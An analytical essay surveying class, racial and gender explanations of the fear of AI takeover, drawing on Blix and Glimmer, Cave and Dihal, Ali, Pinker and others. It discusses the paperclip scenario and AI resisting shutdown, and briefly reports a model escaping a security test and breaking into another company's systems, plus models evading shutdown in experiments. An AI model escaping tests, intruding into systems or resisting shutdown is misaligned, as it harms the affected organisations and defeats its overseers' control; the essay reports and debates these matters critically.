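In 2017 Chiang had explained why capitalists were afraid of AI. He broadened his claim in a later interview to explain why other people might be too, saying that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use technology against us. Hagen Blix, a cognitive scientist who studies syntax, and Ingeborg Glimmer, a computer scientist who works in industry, take up this later remark in *Why We Fear AI* (2025). They reason that if Chiang is right, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and a union dockworker must have different fears, because Schmidt will probably be among those using the technology and the dockworker among those it is used against.

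Blix and Glimmer first consider a more cynical explanation, that the frightening stories are marketing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a venture capital conference in 2023 that the bad outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us". Warning that a product could end the world makes it sound very powerful. Blix and Glimmer see some truth in this explanation, but it doesn't account for why the stories appeal to people with nothing to sell.

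Blix and Glimmer's own explanation begins with climate change, in the book's first chapter, *Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence*. Humanity can now change the climate and seems unable to stop, although nobody appears to have chosen this. Blix gives an example in an interview, Convergence's *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*. Suppose the chief executive of ExxonMobil reads about global warming and decides to leave the oil in the ground. The share price falls, the shareholders vote him out, and his replacement drills. Even if all the executives and shareholders were replaced, the company would still behave as though it wanted the oil. Blix and Glimmer call this a will that is "simultaneously somebody's and nobody's".

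In Blix and Glimmer's view, machines seem to have a drive of their own because of their place in the economy, not their engineering. As a tool, an oil well can extract oil, but as someone's capital it must, because an asset that stops making a profit stops being capital. Blix puts AI models in the same position, since they cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to make and their owners expect a return.

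People find such a drive hard to think about. The cultural critic Mark Fisher argued that nobody can really accept that no one is in charge of global capitalism, even if they know it is true. Blix and Glimmer connect this to a warning from the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues that people who read a language model's text cannot help imagining an author with intentions. When someone at dinner asks if you can pass the salt, you infer that they want it, and you keep making such inferences when the words come from a chatbot. Blix and Glimmer suspect that people merge the missing author of the text with the missing owner of capitalism's drive, so when they hear a machine talk, they attribute to it the only motive they have ever met in a machine, the drive for profit.

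They call this a suspicion, and they give reasons for it but no test. The research on imagined authors makes it likely that people will attribute some intention to a chatbot, but it doesn't show that they will attribute the pursuit of profit rather than, say, loneliness or a wish to please. Researchers could test this by asking people what they think an AI wants and checking whether their answers vary with their experience of work.

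The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Musk was talking about strawberries in 2017 and Alexander was writing about paperclips in January 2018, years before most people had held a conversation with a language model. Language models may have helped the story to spread later.

Nicolas Villarreal, who reviewed the book for the socialist magazine Cosmonaut, objects to the first step. In *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo* (2025), he argues that capitalists can defy the supposed logic of capital because, when competition among them is weak, they can collectively decide not to invest. He thinks they have done so for decades. The ExxonMobil example is open to the same objection. It shows that one executive can't stop drilling on his own, but leaves open whether all the oil companies, or a government, could stop it together. If they could, the drilling does reflect somebody's will.

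### The paperclip story

Blix and Glimmer apply their theory to the best-known story about AI takeover, in which an AI whose sole aim is to make paperclips turns nearly the whole Earth into them, an outcome its makers did not foresee. They regard it as a factory version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which enchanted brooms fetch water until they cause a flood. They would expect the factory setting to make the moral obvious, because always seeking more is normal for a business under capitalism. Blix says in the interview with Convergence that the oil well is "already doing this". But people who tell the story blame the machine's intelligence and overlook the drive for profit.

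The comparison between a company and the paperclip machine fits the machine's endless production better than its aim. A company needs customers to make a profit, so it would go bankrupt if it killed them or kept making more paperclips than they would buy. The AI in the story doesn't need people to achieve its aim.

The argument behind the story does not depend on a factory either. Bostrom also imagined a mind that counts grains of sand, and Omohundro's robot plays chess. Nobody makes money from either activity, and the reasoning about shutdown and resources is the same, so an economist's objection to the paperclips would not weaken the case for an AI takeover. However, the famous versions are about paperclips and strawberries, which companies make and sell, and hardly anyone repeats the one about sand. Blix and Glimmer's theory is more useful for explaining that difference in popularity than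 for explaining why philosophers believed the argument.

In August 2026, a writer for Common Dreams extended the comparison from companies to empires. The essay was a reply to the American senator Bernie Sanders, who had called loss of control the greatest danger of AI. The writer argues that over five centuries of European and American capital, people have learned to hear "smart" as "good at extraction", and that the human intelligence used to run plantations, and to ship grain out of Ireland and Bengal during famines, was the kind people most admired. On this view, people who dread a superintelligent machine are imagining a company boardroom that thinks faster, and cannot imagine a greater mind that is also more generous. The writer concedes that nothing guarantees the machines will be generous, so the essay criticises how people imagine superintelligence but does not show that it would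 be safe.

### Professionals and the loss of standing

Blix and Glimmer also have an account of the people in the middle, who own little capital but have done well out of their education. They start with an Amazon warehouse, where software analyzes video of workers putting goods on shelves and scores how well they do it. Amazon automated the supervising before the shelving because shelving demands constant hand-eye coordination. Yet supervising is the higher-ranking job, since a supervisor has power over other people. In a passage that Villarreal quotes, Blix and Glimmer argue that the supervising software, rather than a shelving robot, reminds people of Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

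Blix and Glimmer explain this by the belief that people at the top of a hierarchy are there because they are more intelligent. The philosopher Stephen Cave has studied that belief's history in race and empire. Software that can do a supervisor's job but not a shelf-stacker's makes the belief look like an excuse. Professionals then have to imagine being treated like the people below them, a prospect Blix and Glimmer say professionals find "as scary as the thought of death". McCorduck's remark about men who had always been the cleverest people around applies the same idea to sex and race instead of occupation.

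Professionals have money at stake as well as pride. In the interview, Blix describes what happened to skilled metalworkers between about the 1940s and the 1970s. Cutting a complicated part from a block of metal once took a specialist, who could bargain for high pay. Then engineers built machines that calculated the cuts from a design, and employers could hire someone cheaper. Blix calls this deskilling, meaning that employers no longer have to pay for a skill, whether or not the worker still has it. If a specialist earns $30 an hour and takes an hour over each part, a machine that halves the time and one that halves the wage both cut the labour cost per part to $15. Because the saving is the same, the search for profit produces both kinds of machine.

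For decades, the people who designed such machines gained from other people's deskilling. Blix thinks AI is now deskilling them too, along with writers, artists and others who work with words or images. Hogan (2025), in *Deskill, with Hagen Blix*, summarises his view as being that this threat is the source of the fear of AI, except among billionaire chief executives. He adds that teachers and therapists often take pride in their work and worry that AI will make it worse as well as cheaper.

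These are good reasons to fear for one's job, but a fear of extinction is different. Someone could lose salary and standing to a chatbot without believing it would kill anyone. Blix and Glimmer connect the two fears by saying that demotion feels as bad as death, but they would need to show that people who dread demotion are more likely to expect catastrophe.

Villarreal doubts the account for two other reasons. He thinks people are more afraid of moving robots than of surveillance software, and he cites YouTube comments on videos by the robot maker Boston Dynamics. He also suggests that people fear a general ability that anyone could use for any purpose. YouTube comments are weak evidence, but Blix and Glimmer offer no better evidence that people fear surveillance software more.

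His other objection is more damaging. By his account, the people who first raised the alarm about runaway AI, almost twenty years before his review, were socially isolated teenagers on internet forums such as LessWrong, not professionals with careers to protect. They wrote many essays explaining why they expected AI to get out of control, and Villarreal complains that the book never takes their arguments seriously. He is a Marxist who agrees with much of what Blix and Glimmer say about surveillance and control at work, so his complaint is hard to dismiss as loyalty to Silicon Valley.

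### Who gains from the warnings

O'Sullivan is more interested in who profits from the fear than in who feels it. He points out that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence, such as Altman and Musk, are also racing to build it. Their warnings cast them as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that supports the case for huge investment, little regulation and decisions made by a few people. The usual forecast that machines will match human intelligence in five to twenty years also helps them, because it is soon enough to justify spending money now and far enough away to delay being held to account.

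O'Sullivan's best evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave unless he came back. Microsoft, the main funder, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that the talk of saving humanity is abandoned whenever it conflicts with profit.

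The episode shows that commercial interests were stronger than the board. But someone who fears an AI takeover would draw a gloomier lesson, because the people whose job was to restrain the company could not even replace its chief executive. Nor does the fact that someone gains from a warning show that the gain produced it. O'Sullivan grants that Bostrom organised scattered fears into a rigorous framework, and that earlier theorists clarified questions of control that later proved useful. He objects to what happens to such ideas when companies and governments take them up.

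The Common Dreams writer applies the same suspicion to more recent events. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had escaped a security test and hacked into another company's systems after a contractor mistakenly gave it access to the open internet. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were seeking stock market valuations of nearly a trillion dollars, had made similar disclosures in the preceding weeks. The writer remarks that a rogue agent "doubles as a press release". That may well be true, but the writer does not deny that the break-ins happened, and companies can benefit from disclosing real break-ins.

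### Who should be afraid

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict.

| Account | Who should be most afraid | What they should be afraid of |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters expect exploitation (Cross) | Employers, especially harsh ones | Machines that treat them as they treat workers |
| Superintelligence as a startup (Chiang in 2017) | Founders and investors in fast-growing technology firms | A competitor that nothing can stop |
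| Superintelligence as capital (Blix and Glimmer) | Every class, for different reasons | For owners, revolt or a ruin they feel unable to prevent; for workers, machines that control them |
| Loss of standing (Blix and Glimmer) | Professionals whose work AI can do | Treatment like that of the people below them |
| Warnings as strategy (O'Sullivan) | Nobody in particular, but people who build and fund AI should issue the most warnings | Whatever makes the builders look indispensable |

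The theories differ on whether a warehouse worker has a special reason to fear machines. Cross's theory gives her none, and she might even sympathise with them. Blix and Glimmer's gives her a strong one, because software that scores her work may already decide whether she keeps her job. Sanders employs no factory hands and sells no AI, yet he ranks loss of control above unemployment and surveillance. He is only one man, but neither Cross nor O'Sullivan would have predicted his view. He has also said that the richest people in the world are building "a runaway train with no brakes", so Blix and Glimmer could count him as someone who fears AI because he fears its owners.

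Class explanations could apply to almost anyone's fear, which is a weakness. According to the book's blurb at the bookshop Firestorm, the fear of an AI uprising may be about alienation for the working class and about revolution for the ruling class. If every class has its own reason to be afraid, no finding about which class is more afraid could count against the theory. To test it, researchers would have to ask people why they are afraid and check whether owners and workers give the different reasons that the theory assigns to them.

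Surveys usually record income and education instead of class, which makes the test even harder. A highly paid surgeon and the owner of a chain of laundries may fall into the same income bracket, but Cross would expect the owner to be more frightened, while the theory about lost standing implies the surgeon would be.

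## Race and colonial history as explanations

Blix and Glimmer explain the fears of professionals by their belief that the cleverest people belong at the top. People have also used this belief to justify slavery and empire, and some scholars think this history explains why people expect a superintelligent machine to dominate them. Others point to the actors who play the machines, or to white people's anxiety about losing power. They disagree about whether the frightening machine stands for the peoples Europeans conquered or for the Europeans themselves.

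### Intelligence as a claim to rule

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) examines how people have used the idea of intelligence, rather than what intelligence is. He begins with Aristotle, who taught that people who possess reason are marked out from birth to rule and others to obey. Aristotle believed that men who worked with their minds had more reason than men who worked with their hands, that men had more than women, and that humans had more than animals. He considered anyone who lacked reason a slave by nature and better off with a master.

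For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans based authority on other things, such as piety, inheritance or the will of God. Cave dates the return of Aristotle's argument to the seventeenth century. Republicans wanted talent to replace birth as the qualification for power, and colonisers needed to justify taking other people's land and enslaving them. Colonisers could present their rule as a duty if they claimed that the people they colonised were less intelligent. European technology made conquest possible, and Europeans then treated it as proof that they were more intelligent.

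In the nineteenth century, scientists tried to put numbers on the racial ranking. They first measured skulls, but that effort had collapsed by the middle of the century. In 1869 Francis Galton claimed that mental ability was hereditary and determined success in life, and he later coined the word "eugenics" for breeding better human stock. Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test solely to identify children who needed special education, but American eugenicists used it to rank whole populations. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the army's tests of 1.75 million people to place "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. His book contributed to much stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his analysis of racial difference was baseless.

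Cave argues that people who have absorbed this tradition will expect a more intelligent machine to become their master. He also uses the tradition to explain Crawford's observation that the loudest voices on superintelligence are affluent white men. Their position has long rested on a claim to superior intelligence, so a cleverer machine would force them to give up either the position or the belief that justifies it. He suggests that others might worry less because people who claim to be superior already oppress them.

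Someone whose grandparents lived under colonial rule could easily be more concerned about AI, because they have better reason than most to expect bad treatment from a power that considers itself superior. Cave says only that such people "might" be less concerned, and his historical account can't show which reaction is more common.

Aristotle's argument also concerns who ought to rule, while the argument that an AI could take over concerns what a machine would be able and inclined to do. Bostrom doesn't claim that a superintelligence would deserve its power. A person can reject everything Aristotle said about natural slaves and still think that a much cleverer opponent would probably win.

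Cave's history bears on one premise of the takeover argument, that intelligence brings power. If Europeans conquered with better weapons and afterwards credited their success to better minds, the history of empire gives that premise less support than it seems to. Cave makes a similar objection to a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. People in earlier centuries would have given as much credit to industriousness, frugality and moral virtue, and even Galton thought achievement also took zeal and hard work. Someone who fears a takeover can answer that "intelligence" means skill at achieving goals of any kind, including the persistence and talent for persuasion that IQ tests don't measure. Cave accepts that the scientists' sentence might be true under such a broad definition. But whether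 one machine would have all those talents is then a separate question.

Some critics trace the present ambition to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as flexible as a person's, to eugenics. Ali (2024), in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, cites the cultural theorist David Golumbia, who connected that ambition to white supremacy through a shared preoccupation with IQ. A defender can reply, as Cave himself does, that the racist uses of intelligence testing do not discredit the whole science. The takeover argument also depends very little on that science, since Omohundro's chess robot could resist being switched off whether or not its intelligence can be measured by IQ.

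Eugenics also fits one of the two fears much better than the other. The eugenicists were afraid of people they considered less intelligent. Lewis Terman, who adapted Binet's test for Americans, called such people a grave problem because of their "unusually prolific breeding". Robert Allerton Parker wrote something very similar in 1922, when he compared the Robots of *R.U.R.* with a proletariat that multiplied too fast. People who warn of a takeover are afraid of something more intelligent than themselves. A critic who traces their fear to eugenics has to explain how a fear of lesser intelligence became a fear of greater intelligence.

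### Why the rebels are white

Most of the machines that rebel on screen look white, like the slave owners. This is a problem for the view that the robot uprising is a slave revolt in disguise, because the rebels might then be expected to look like the people whom white Europeans and Americans enslaved. Cave and Dihal's *The Whiteness of AI* (2020) lists the Terminator, RoboCop, the replicants of *Blade Runner* and Ava, the android in *Ex Machina* (2014), all played by white actors. White actors also voice HAL in *2001* and Samantha, the operating system in *Her*. In April 2020 Cave and Dihal searched Google for images of "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence robot" and found that most of the humanoid figures had white surfaces, European features or both.

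Cave and Dihal base their explanation on what the sociologist Joe Feagin calls the white racial frame, the stereotypes, images and narratives that uphold a racial hierarchy with white people at the top. They offer three interpretations of why machines are portrayed as white. One is that white designers and film-makers treat white as the default and make machines that look like themselves without noticing. Cave and Dihal find this insufficient, because the same industries have often portrayed aliens as belonging to other races. In the *Flash Gordon* comics, for instance, the artists drew Ming the Merciless, emperor of the planet Mongo, as an East Asian villain.

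They put more weight on the qualities that people expect AI to have. People who share the frame see intelligence, professional skill and power as belonging only to white people, so they imagine a machine with all three as white. They also suggest that white robot servants let white people picture a life of leisure without the women of colour who now do much of the cleaning and caring.

Cave and Dihal use the second of these ideas to explain why the rebel machines are portrayed as white. They argue that a white audience cannot imagine being surpassed by Black machines, so the rebels have to be exaggerated versions of the audience. They say this holds even in *Blade Runner*, whose plot clearly follows a slave rebellion, and also for the Terminator, played by the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger.

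This resolves the puzzle but changes what the fear is about. An audience that fears Schwarzenegger is afraid of a stronger version of itself, not of people it has wronged. White casting is therefore evidence for projection and against the idea that the machines represent the oppressed. It also leaves slavery with little role in the explanation, except as the source of the plot.

Ming the Merciless is also a problem for this account. He is a tyrant who rules a planet, so white Americans in 1934 could imagine a powerful enemy who was not white. Cave and Dihal might answer that Ming is dangerous but not superior, since Flash Gordon can beat him, but by that reasoning the Terminator isn't superior either, because people beat it too.

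Ordinary casting habits may explain much of the pattern. Hollywood has given most of its leading roles, human or machine, to white actors. Showing that machines are a special case would require comparing how often white actors play them with how often white actors play human villains in films of the same period. Cave and Dihal give no such count and describe their methods as qualitative.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow describes a dilemma for designers that suggests another reason. A robot servant that looks Black or Asian seems to revive racist ideas about who should serve, so a cautious designer might make it white. A cautious casting director might choose a white actor to play a rebellious servant for the same reason. This could explain some recent films, but hardly the robot Maria in *Metropolis* (1927).

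### Disputes over the evidence

Quillette's *The White of the AI*, a hostile review, attacks the examples in Cave and Dihal's paper. It counts only 39 images, and says the 18 from the search for robots show fewer than ten different robots, most of which were never built. It argues that robots are white because plastic is, and that a white robot suggests race about as much as a white fridge does. It also lists counterexamples, including the Japanese android Kyoko in *Ex Machina*, the metal skeletons in the *Terminator* films and the robots that the engineer Hiroshi Ishiguro built to look like himself.

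The objection about sample size is fair, since two searches on one day can't show what a culture imagines. But the reviewer treats the pictures as the whole case and overlooks the films that Cave and Dihal discuss. The reviewer accuses them of leaving out the television series *Westworld* and the robot Pepper, but they mention both. The colour of plastic may explain why Pepper is white, but it doesn't explain the casting of Rutger Hauer as the leader of the replicants. In *Whiteness and Colourblindness*, Bayer (2022) argues more mildly for finer distinctions among the racial and cultural identities of robots in films.

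In *More than Skin Deep*, the philosopher Shelley Park (2021) accepts that AI is mostly portrayed as white but doubts that an actor's skin colour determines what a character represents. She describes the Terminator as a "dark" figure whom the film keeps in shadow, among metal androids with the same glowing red eyes, and whose mission is to kill the white mother of humanity's saviour. She reads the film as a story about savages overrunning a morally superior white humanity. She adds that casting Black actors would not necessarily change such stories. James Earl Jones, who was Black, voiced Darth Vader, and *Star Wars* still identifies darkness with evil.

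Park also thinks some stories of revolt have a different motive, "white fear of its own monstrosity". In *Westworld* and the British series *Humans*, machines recover memories of how people have abused them and then fight back. In her view, white people like to think of themselves as morally innocent, but servants, human or artificial, remind them that their comfort depends on exploitation. They fear revolt because they know, at some level, that it would be justified.

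In reply, Cave and Dihal agreed that white machines come in many kinds, but regarded this variety as a privilege that nonwhite machines do not share. In *Ex Machina* the white android is eloquent and escapes, while Kyoko is a silent servant whom her maker abuses, and an earlier Black model appears without a head. Cave and Dihal maintained their position on the Terminator. They saw his sculpted body as a victory of mind over flesh, a virtue that white culture claims for itself, and pointed out that the Terminators have to pass as white to carry out their missions.

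The Terminator stands for the colonised in one reading and for the coloniser in the other. Both readings fit the film, but neither shows what frightened people in the cinema. For *R.U.R.*, Higbie could draw on reviewers who said whom the Robots reminded them of. A comparable study of letters and reviews from 1984 would do more to settle the argument about the Terminator than further analysis of Schwarzenegger's physique.

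### Experiments on robots given a race

Psychologists have tested whether people see robots as having a race. In *Robots and Racism*, Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018) recoloured pictures of Nao, a small humanoid robot, to match the skin tones of white and Black people in stock photographs. They asked participants to state the robot's race and let them answer that the question did not apply. According to Cave and Dihal, 7% to 20% chose that answer, depending on the experiment, while 53% to 70% named the race that matched the colouring.

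Bartneck and colleagues then adapted a test that psychologists had introduced in 2002 to study how police officers decide whether to shoot. In the original video game, Black and white men appeared holding either a gun or something harmless, and participants had to shoot only the armed men. Participants fired sooner at an armed man if he was Black and were quicker to spare an unarmed man if he was white. Bartneck and colleagues added robots to the game and found the same bias against those coloured to look Black.

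A 2019 follow-up by Addison, Bartneck and Yogeeswaran tested whether the effect held for robots other than Nao and what happened when some of the robots were brown. Cave and Dihal cite it for the claim that people show the bias whatever their own race. Built In's *Do Robots Have a Race?* describes it under the heading "Brown Robots Level the Playing Field", which suggests that the bias may depend on people seeing robots of only two colours.

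Megan Strait and colleagues (2018) analysed comments on three online videos of female androids, one Black, one white and one East Asian. Comments about the Black android were significantly more negative than those about the other two. The Black and East Asian androids each attracted more than twice as many dehumanising remarks as the white one. Unlike the game, this study used comments that people had written without a researcher asking them about race.

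These findings show prejudice against people carrying over to machines. Bartneck told the technology site TNW (2019) that the bias against black robots "is a result of bias against African Americans", since hardly anyone has had the chance to form opinions about groups of robots. *Do robots have race?*, a later paper from the same team, is more cautious. It notes that people identified the robots' race when asked, and calls for new experiments based on a better understanding of what race is. *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (2025) examines how racial priming and the type of job affect which robot people select.

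These experiments do not explain the fear of a takeover. A participant who shoots too quickly at a dark robot holding a gun is reacting to a supposed criminal, and need not believe that robots will ever rule anyone. If anything, the results count against the claim that white audiences find white machines more threatening, since people seem to treat the darker robot as more dangerous in a direct encounter. They may still find a white robot easier to imagine as a ruler, but the experiments did not test that.

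The studies also do not settle the argument about white plastic, because Bartneck's team used realistic skin tones. Built In points out that nobody had yet checked whether people attribute a race to solid white or solid black robots. The reviewer's comparison with a fridge could therefore be right about Pepper, even though people readily assign a race to robots with human skin tones.

To test the rival theories, researchers could give people the same story of a machine takeover, illustrated with a white, Black or Asian android, and ask how frightening and believable they find it. If the fear comes from the expectation of revenge, the Black android should frighten white participants most. If Cave and Dihal are right, the white android should seem the most believable conqueror. If the android's race makes no difference, race may have shaped the films but have little to do with the fear.

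### Existential risk and "White Crisis"

Syed Mustafa Ali, of the Open University, makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on how machines look. In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (2019), he links talk of AI as an existential risk to a recurring anxiety among white people that others are challenging their dominance. He takes the term "White Crisis" largely from the geographer Alastair Bonnett, who found that British books on the decline of the white race appeared when white supremacism was most openly part of public life. Ali sees the crisis returning in Donald Trump's election, Brexit and the rise of the far right.

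Ali's argument depends on reading "the world" in "the end of the world" as the global order that grew out of Columbus's voyages, with the West at its centre and everyone else at the edge. On this reading, an apocalypse is the end of that order, even if the people who predict it talk about humanity as a whole. Ali builds on the work of Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who compared hopes for AI with Jewish and Christian visions of the last days, but objects that Geraci left race out.

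Ali also describes how the old hierarchy might survive the crisis. Europeans once distinguished between themselves, as fully human, and the colonised, as less than human. They kept redefining this distinction, first as one between Christians and heathens, then as one between Europeans, or whites, and everyone else. He calls this process "algorithmic racism", using the algorithm as a metaphor for a procedure that repeats with variations. Now that the formerly excluded have claimed the status of human beings, he argues, white people aim to become transhuman, enhanced by technology, so that the merely human become the new inferiors.

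In 2024 Ali went further, arguing that whiteness, in the form of AI, is trying to take God's former place at the top of the hierarchy. He borrows the German jurist Carl Schmitt's idea that the sovereign is whoever can suspend the law. As an example, he cites the powerful states that have held up a treaty against autonomous weapons, naming the United States and China. China's inclusion is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the power above the law is white.

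Ali's main evidence is the makeup of the community of people with apocalyptic expectations of AI, which he describes as overwhelmingly white, male and Western. His example is the March 2017 British edition of *Wired*, which introduced "Earth's Guardians", the people who would save humanity from various threats, with a photograph of six white Europeans. The photograph shows whom an editor thought of as humanity's guardians, but not that the six were worried about white dominance.

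He hedges the thesis more than its title suggests. He calls the discourse of existential risk a strategy for maintaining white dominance, "albeit possibly one that is merely rhetorical", and says that the crisis of whiteness contributes to transhumanism without being its only cause. This weaker version needs much less proof, because talk of saving humanity could help keep a small group of Westerners in charge even if every one of them sincerely feared machines and never thought about race.

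The theory explains hope about AI better than fear of it. It explains why some people might want to merge with machines and rise above everyone else. But in the usual warning, the machines kill or disempower all humans, including white people, and a group that wanted to preserve its dominance would gain nothing from that. Ali answers that apocalyptic thinking has always joined the end of the world to a coming paradise, and that people describe AI in both ways. Many people do, but those who expect only catastrophe are not planning to rise above anyone.

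The timing of the warnings is hard to use as evidence either way. Ali places crises of whiteness around the 1920s, the 1960s and the 2010s. Čapek wrote in the first period, Good in the second, and Musk issued his warnings in the third. But Omohundro and Bostrom set out instrumental convergence in 2008 and 2012, before Trump and Brexit. The crises are so frequent and so loosely dated that most warnings will fall near one.

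In the 1920s, at least one influential critic connected the robots' revolt in *R.U.R.* with the supposed threat to white civilisation, so the evidence for that decade goes beyond a coincidence of dates. When Corbin reviewed the play, he thought of a bestseller by Lothrop Stoddard, whose previous bestseller, *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920), is Ali's example of the literature of White Crisis. Showing a similar link today would require evidence that people who warn of an AI takeover draw on such books, or surveys in which white people who worry about losing their majority also worry more about machines.

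Ali concludes that the plausibility of apocalyptic AI should be judged in political terms, those of race and religion, and "not philosophical, theological, or scientific" ones. This is an unusually strong form of the debunking claim. Politics can explain whose warnings about the end of the world get heard. But whether a capable machine would resist shutdown depends on how its makers train it and what it can access, and people of any race could check whether it would.

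### Conquest as guilt and as precedent

Some people who imagine domination by a superior power mention colonialism openly, so nobody has to uncover it. Cave's example is *The War of the Worlds* (1898), in which H. G. Wells connected superior intelligence with conquest long before anyone worried about computers. Wells's narrator asks readers not to judge the invading Martians too harshly, and reminds them that European settlers had waged a war of extermination against the Tasmanians. (Wells, like many of his contemporaries, wrongly believed that none had survived.)

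A comparison like this can express guilt. It shows English readers what it is like to be on the other side, and they may feel that the Martians are a punishment, which is close to Park's reading of robot revolts. But the comparison also works as a precedent, a known case in which a society with much better weapons met one without them. People can cite that precedent without feeling guilty, and a Tasmanian could do so with more authority than Wells.

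Someone who uses colonial history as a precedent has to care about its details, such as how large the technological advantage was and whether the conquerors depended on local allies, and should worry less if AI turns out to differ on those points. A fear that comes from guilt would not depend on these details. The critics' explanation is therefore more plausible when someone compares AI to a conquistador but takes no interest in how the conquest happened.

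The Quillette review tries to dismiss the racial explanation, but it also supports treating colonial history as a precedent. Its author argues that race was accidental to colonialism, because "any culture with superior technology" can conquer one with inferior technology. If so, people have some reason to fear a machine with far better technology than theirs, whatever it looks like and however they have treated it.

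Cave's history suggests that European conquest depended on motive as well as better weapons. Believing that the people they conquered were inferior helped Europeans feel justified. A machine would not need such a belief, but it would still need a motive, and Thorstad doubts that we can assume it would have one.

Most colonial rule is also an imperfect precedent because it ended, whereas an AI takeover would be permanent. The reviewer notes that European empires expanded for four centuries, then fell apart in less than four decades once the colonised had modern rifles. India and Algeria regained their independence because their people had survived to demand it. The peoples whom settlers destroyed before the empires fell are a closer parallel for warnings of human extinction.

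## Gender as an explanation

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear AI mistakenly give machines a male motive, the desire to dominate. Feminist critics also connect the fear with men, but they attribute it to men's fear of losing their own control. These explanations can apply separately, since a man with no power to lose could still make the mistake Pinker describes, and a powerful man could fear losing control even to a machine with no ambition.

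### The machine as an ambitious man

Pinker (2015) wrote *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* for the website Edge, which had asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. He called the fear of computers running amok "a waste of emotional energy". He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that it doesn't supply the goal. In his view, people who imagine robots deposing their masters "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He attributed history's megalomaniacs to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. He found it telling that many of those who predict doom never consider an AI that develops "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocent people or rule over them.

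Pinker's argument depends less on gender than its wording suggests. Even if women were as ambitious as men, he could still say that ambition is a product of evolution and that engineers have no reason to copy it. Three years earlier, Bostrom had similarly warned against expecting an artificial mind to share the loyalties and resentments of an evolved one. Both men separate intelligence from motive, but Bostrom worries that a very clever machine might have any goal, while Pinker is reassured that it need not seek power.

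Pinker's diagnosis fits the uprising of fiction, where Radius announces that he wants to be master over others, much better than it fits the argument for an AI takeover, which relies on instrumental convergence. Omohundro's robot resists being switched off only so that it can keep playing chess. A machine built along Pinker's female lines would have the same kind of reason to resist if it cared only about solving its problem.

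Pinker partly anticipated this reply. In the same essay, he considers an AI that pursues one goal, such as acquiring energy, so effectively that it sacrifices others, such as human safety. He answers that AI is improving slowly enough for engineers to add safeguards as they go, as they did with table saws and space heaters. This answer is a forecast about the speed of progress, and its merit doesn't depend on any claim about alpha males.

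The phrase about alpha males caught on anyway. Two years later, the science writer Michael Shermer used it in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) to argue that doomsday scenarios rest on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence.

### Pinker's answer to the single-minded machine

Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), treats the uprising and the accidental takeover separately. He again attributes the fear of an uprising to a confusion about intelligence. People know that humans have exterminated less intelligent animals and that technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated others, and they expect a smarter machine to do the same to us. Pinker replies that human reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources" because natural selection is a competition. This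 also counts against using colonial conquest as a precedent for AI, since the conquerors were themselves products of that competition.

Pinker calls the fear of an accidental takeover "self-refuting". One of his examples is an AI that floods a town because its makers told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He argues that this would require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to hand it control without testing it, and a machine brilliant enough to overpower everyone but too stupid to see what its makers meant. He sees weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends as part of intelligence, so he thinks engineers couldn't forget to install these abilities.

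The part about the machine's stupidity seems inconsistent with his own principle. If being smart is different from wanting something, then understanding what the engineers meant is different from wanting to do it. For example, an accountant who exploits a tax loophole usually knows what the legislators intended.

The part about human foolishness is stronger, because engineers do test their products. Pinker points out that death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks. But he also explains that they fell because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the rules and designs. Nobody could learn from a permanent takeover in that way. He added in 2019 that no AI program had moved towards taking over the laboratory. Since then, language models have got round shutdowns in experiments, and three AI companies have disclosed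 that their models broke into other organisations' systems. None of this was a takeover, but it makes Pinker's confidence in testing look too high.

Pinker defended his view again in June 2022 in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange on the blog of Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing specialist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on AI safety. Pinker admitted that large neural networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. He still listed "an alpha-male lust for domination" among the things that people wrongly read into machines, but he objected more strongly to the standard scenario in which an AI has one absurdly general goal, such as "cure cancer". On his definition, an intelligent system balances several goals.

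This is his best answer to instrumental convergence, because the argument for takeover is much weaker for an agent that also values leaving people in charge. Pinker and his opponents disagree about how hard it is to give a machine the right values and to check that it has them. He expects ordinary engineering to do both, as it has reduced the danger of falls and fires, but his opponents do not.

Much of the debate was about whether superintelligence is possible. Aaronson asked readers to imagine a program that thinks exactly as Albert Einstein did, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. With enough sped-up geniuses of different kinds, people would have little to do except carry out the machines' ideas and enjoy life, if the machines let them. Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein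 was no Einstein" and cited Einstein's belief that only a world government could save mankind. He also argued that scientists who think a thousand times faster would not speed up science a thousandfold, because their experiments would still take just as long.

In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker compared "superintelligence" with "superpower", a word that everyone understands although nobody will ever meet Superman. Aaronson replied that the width of the birth canal and a shortage of energy had limited the size of the human brain, so the brain is unlikely to be anywhere near the best that physics allows.

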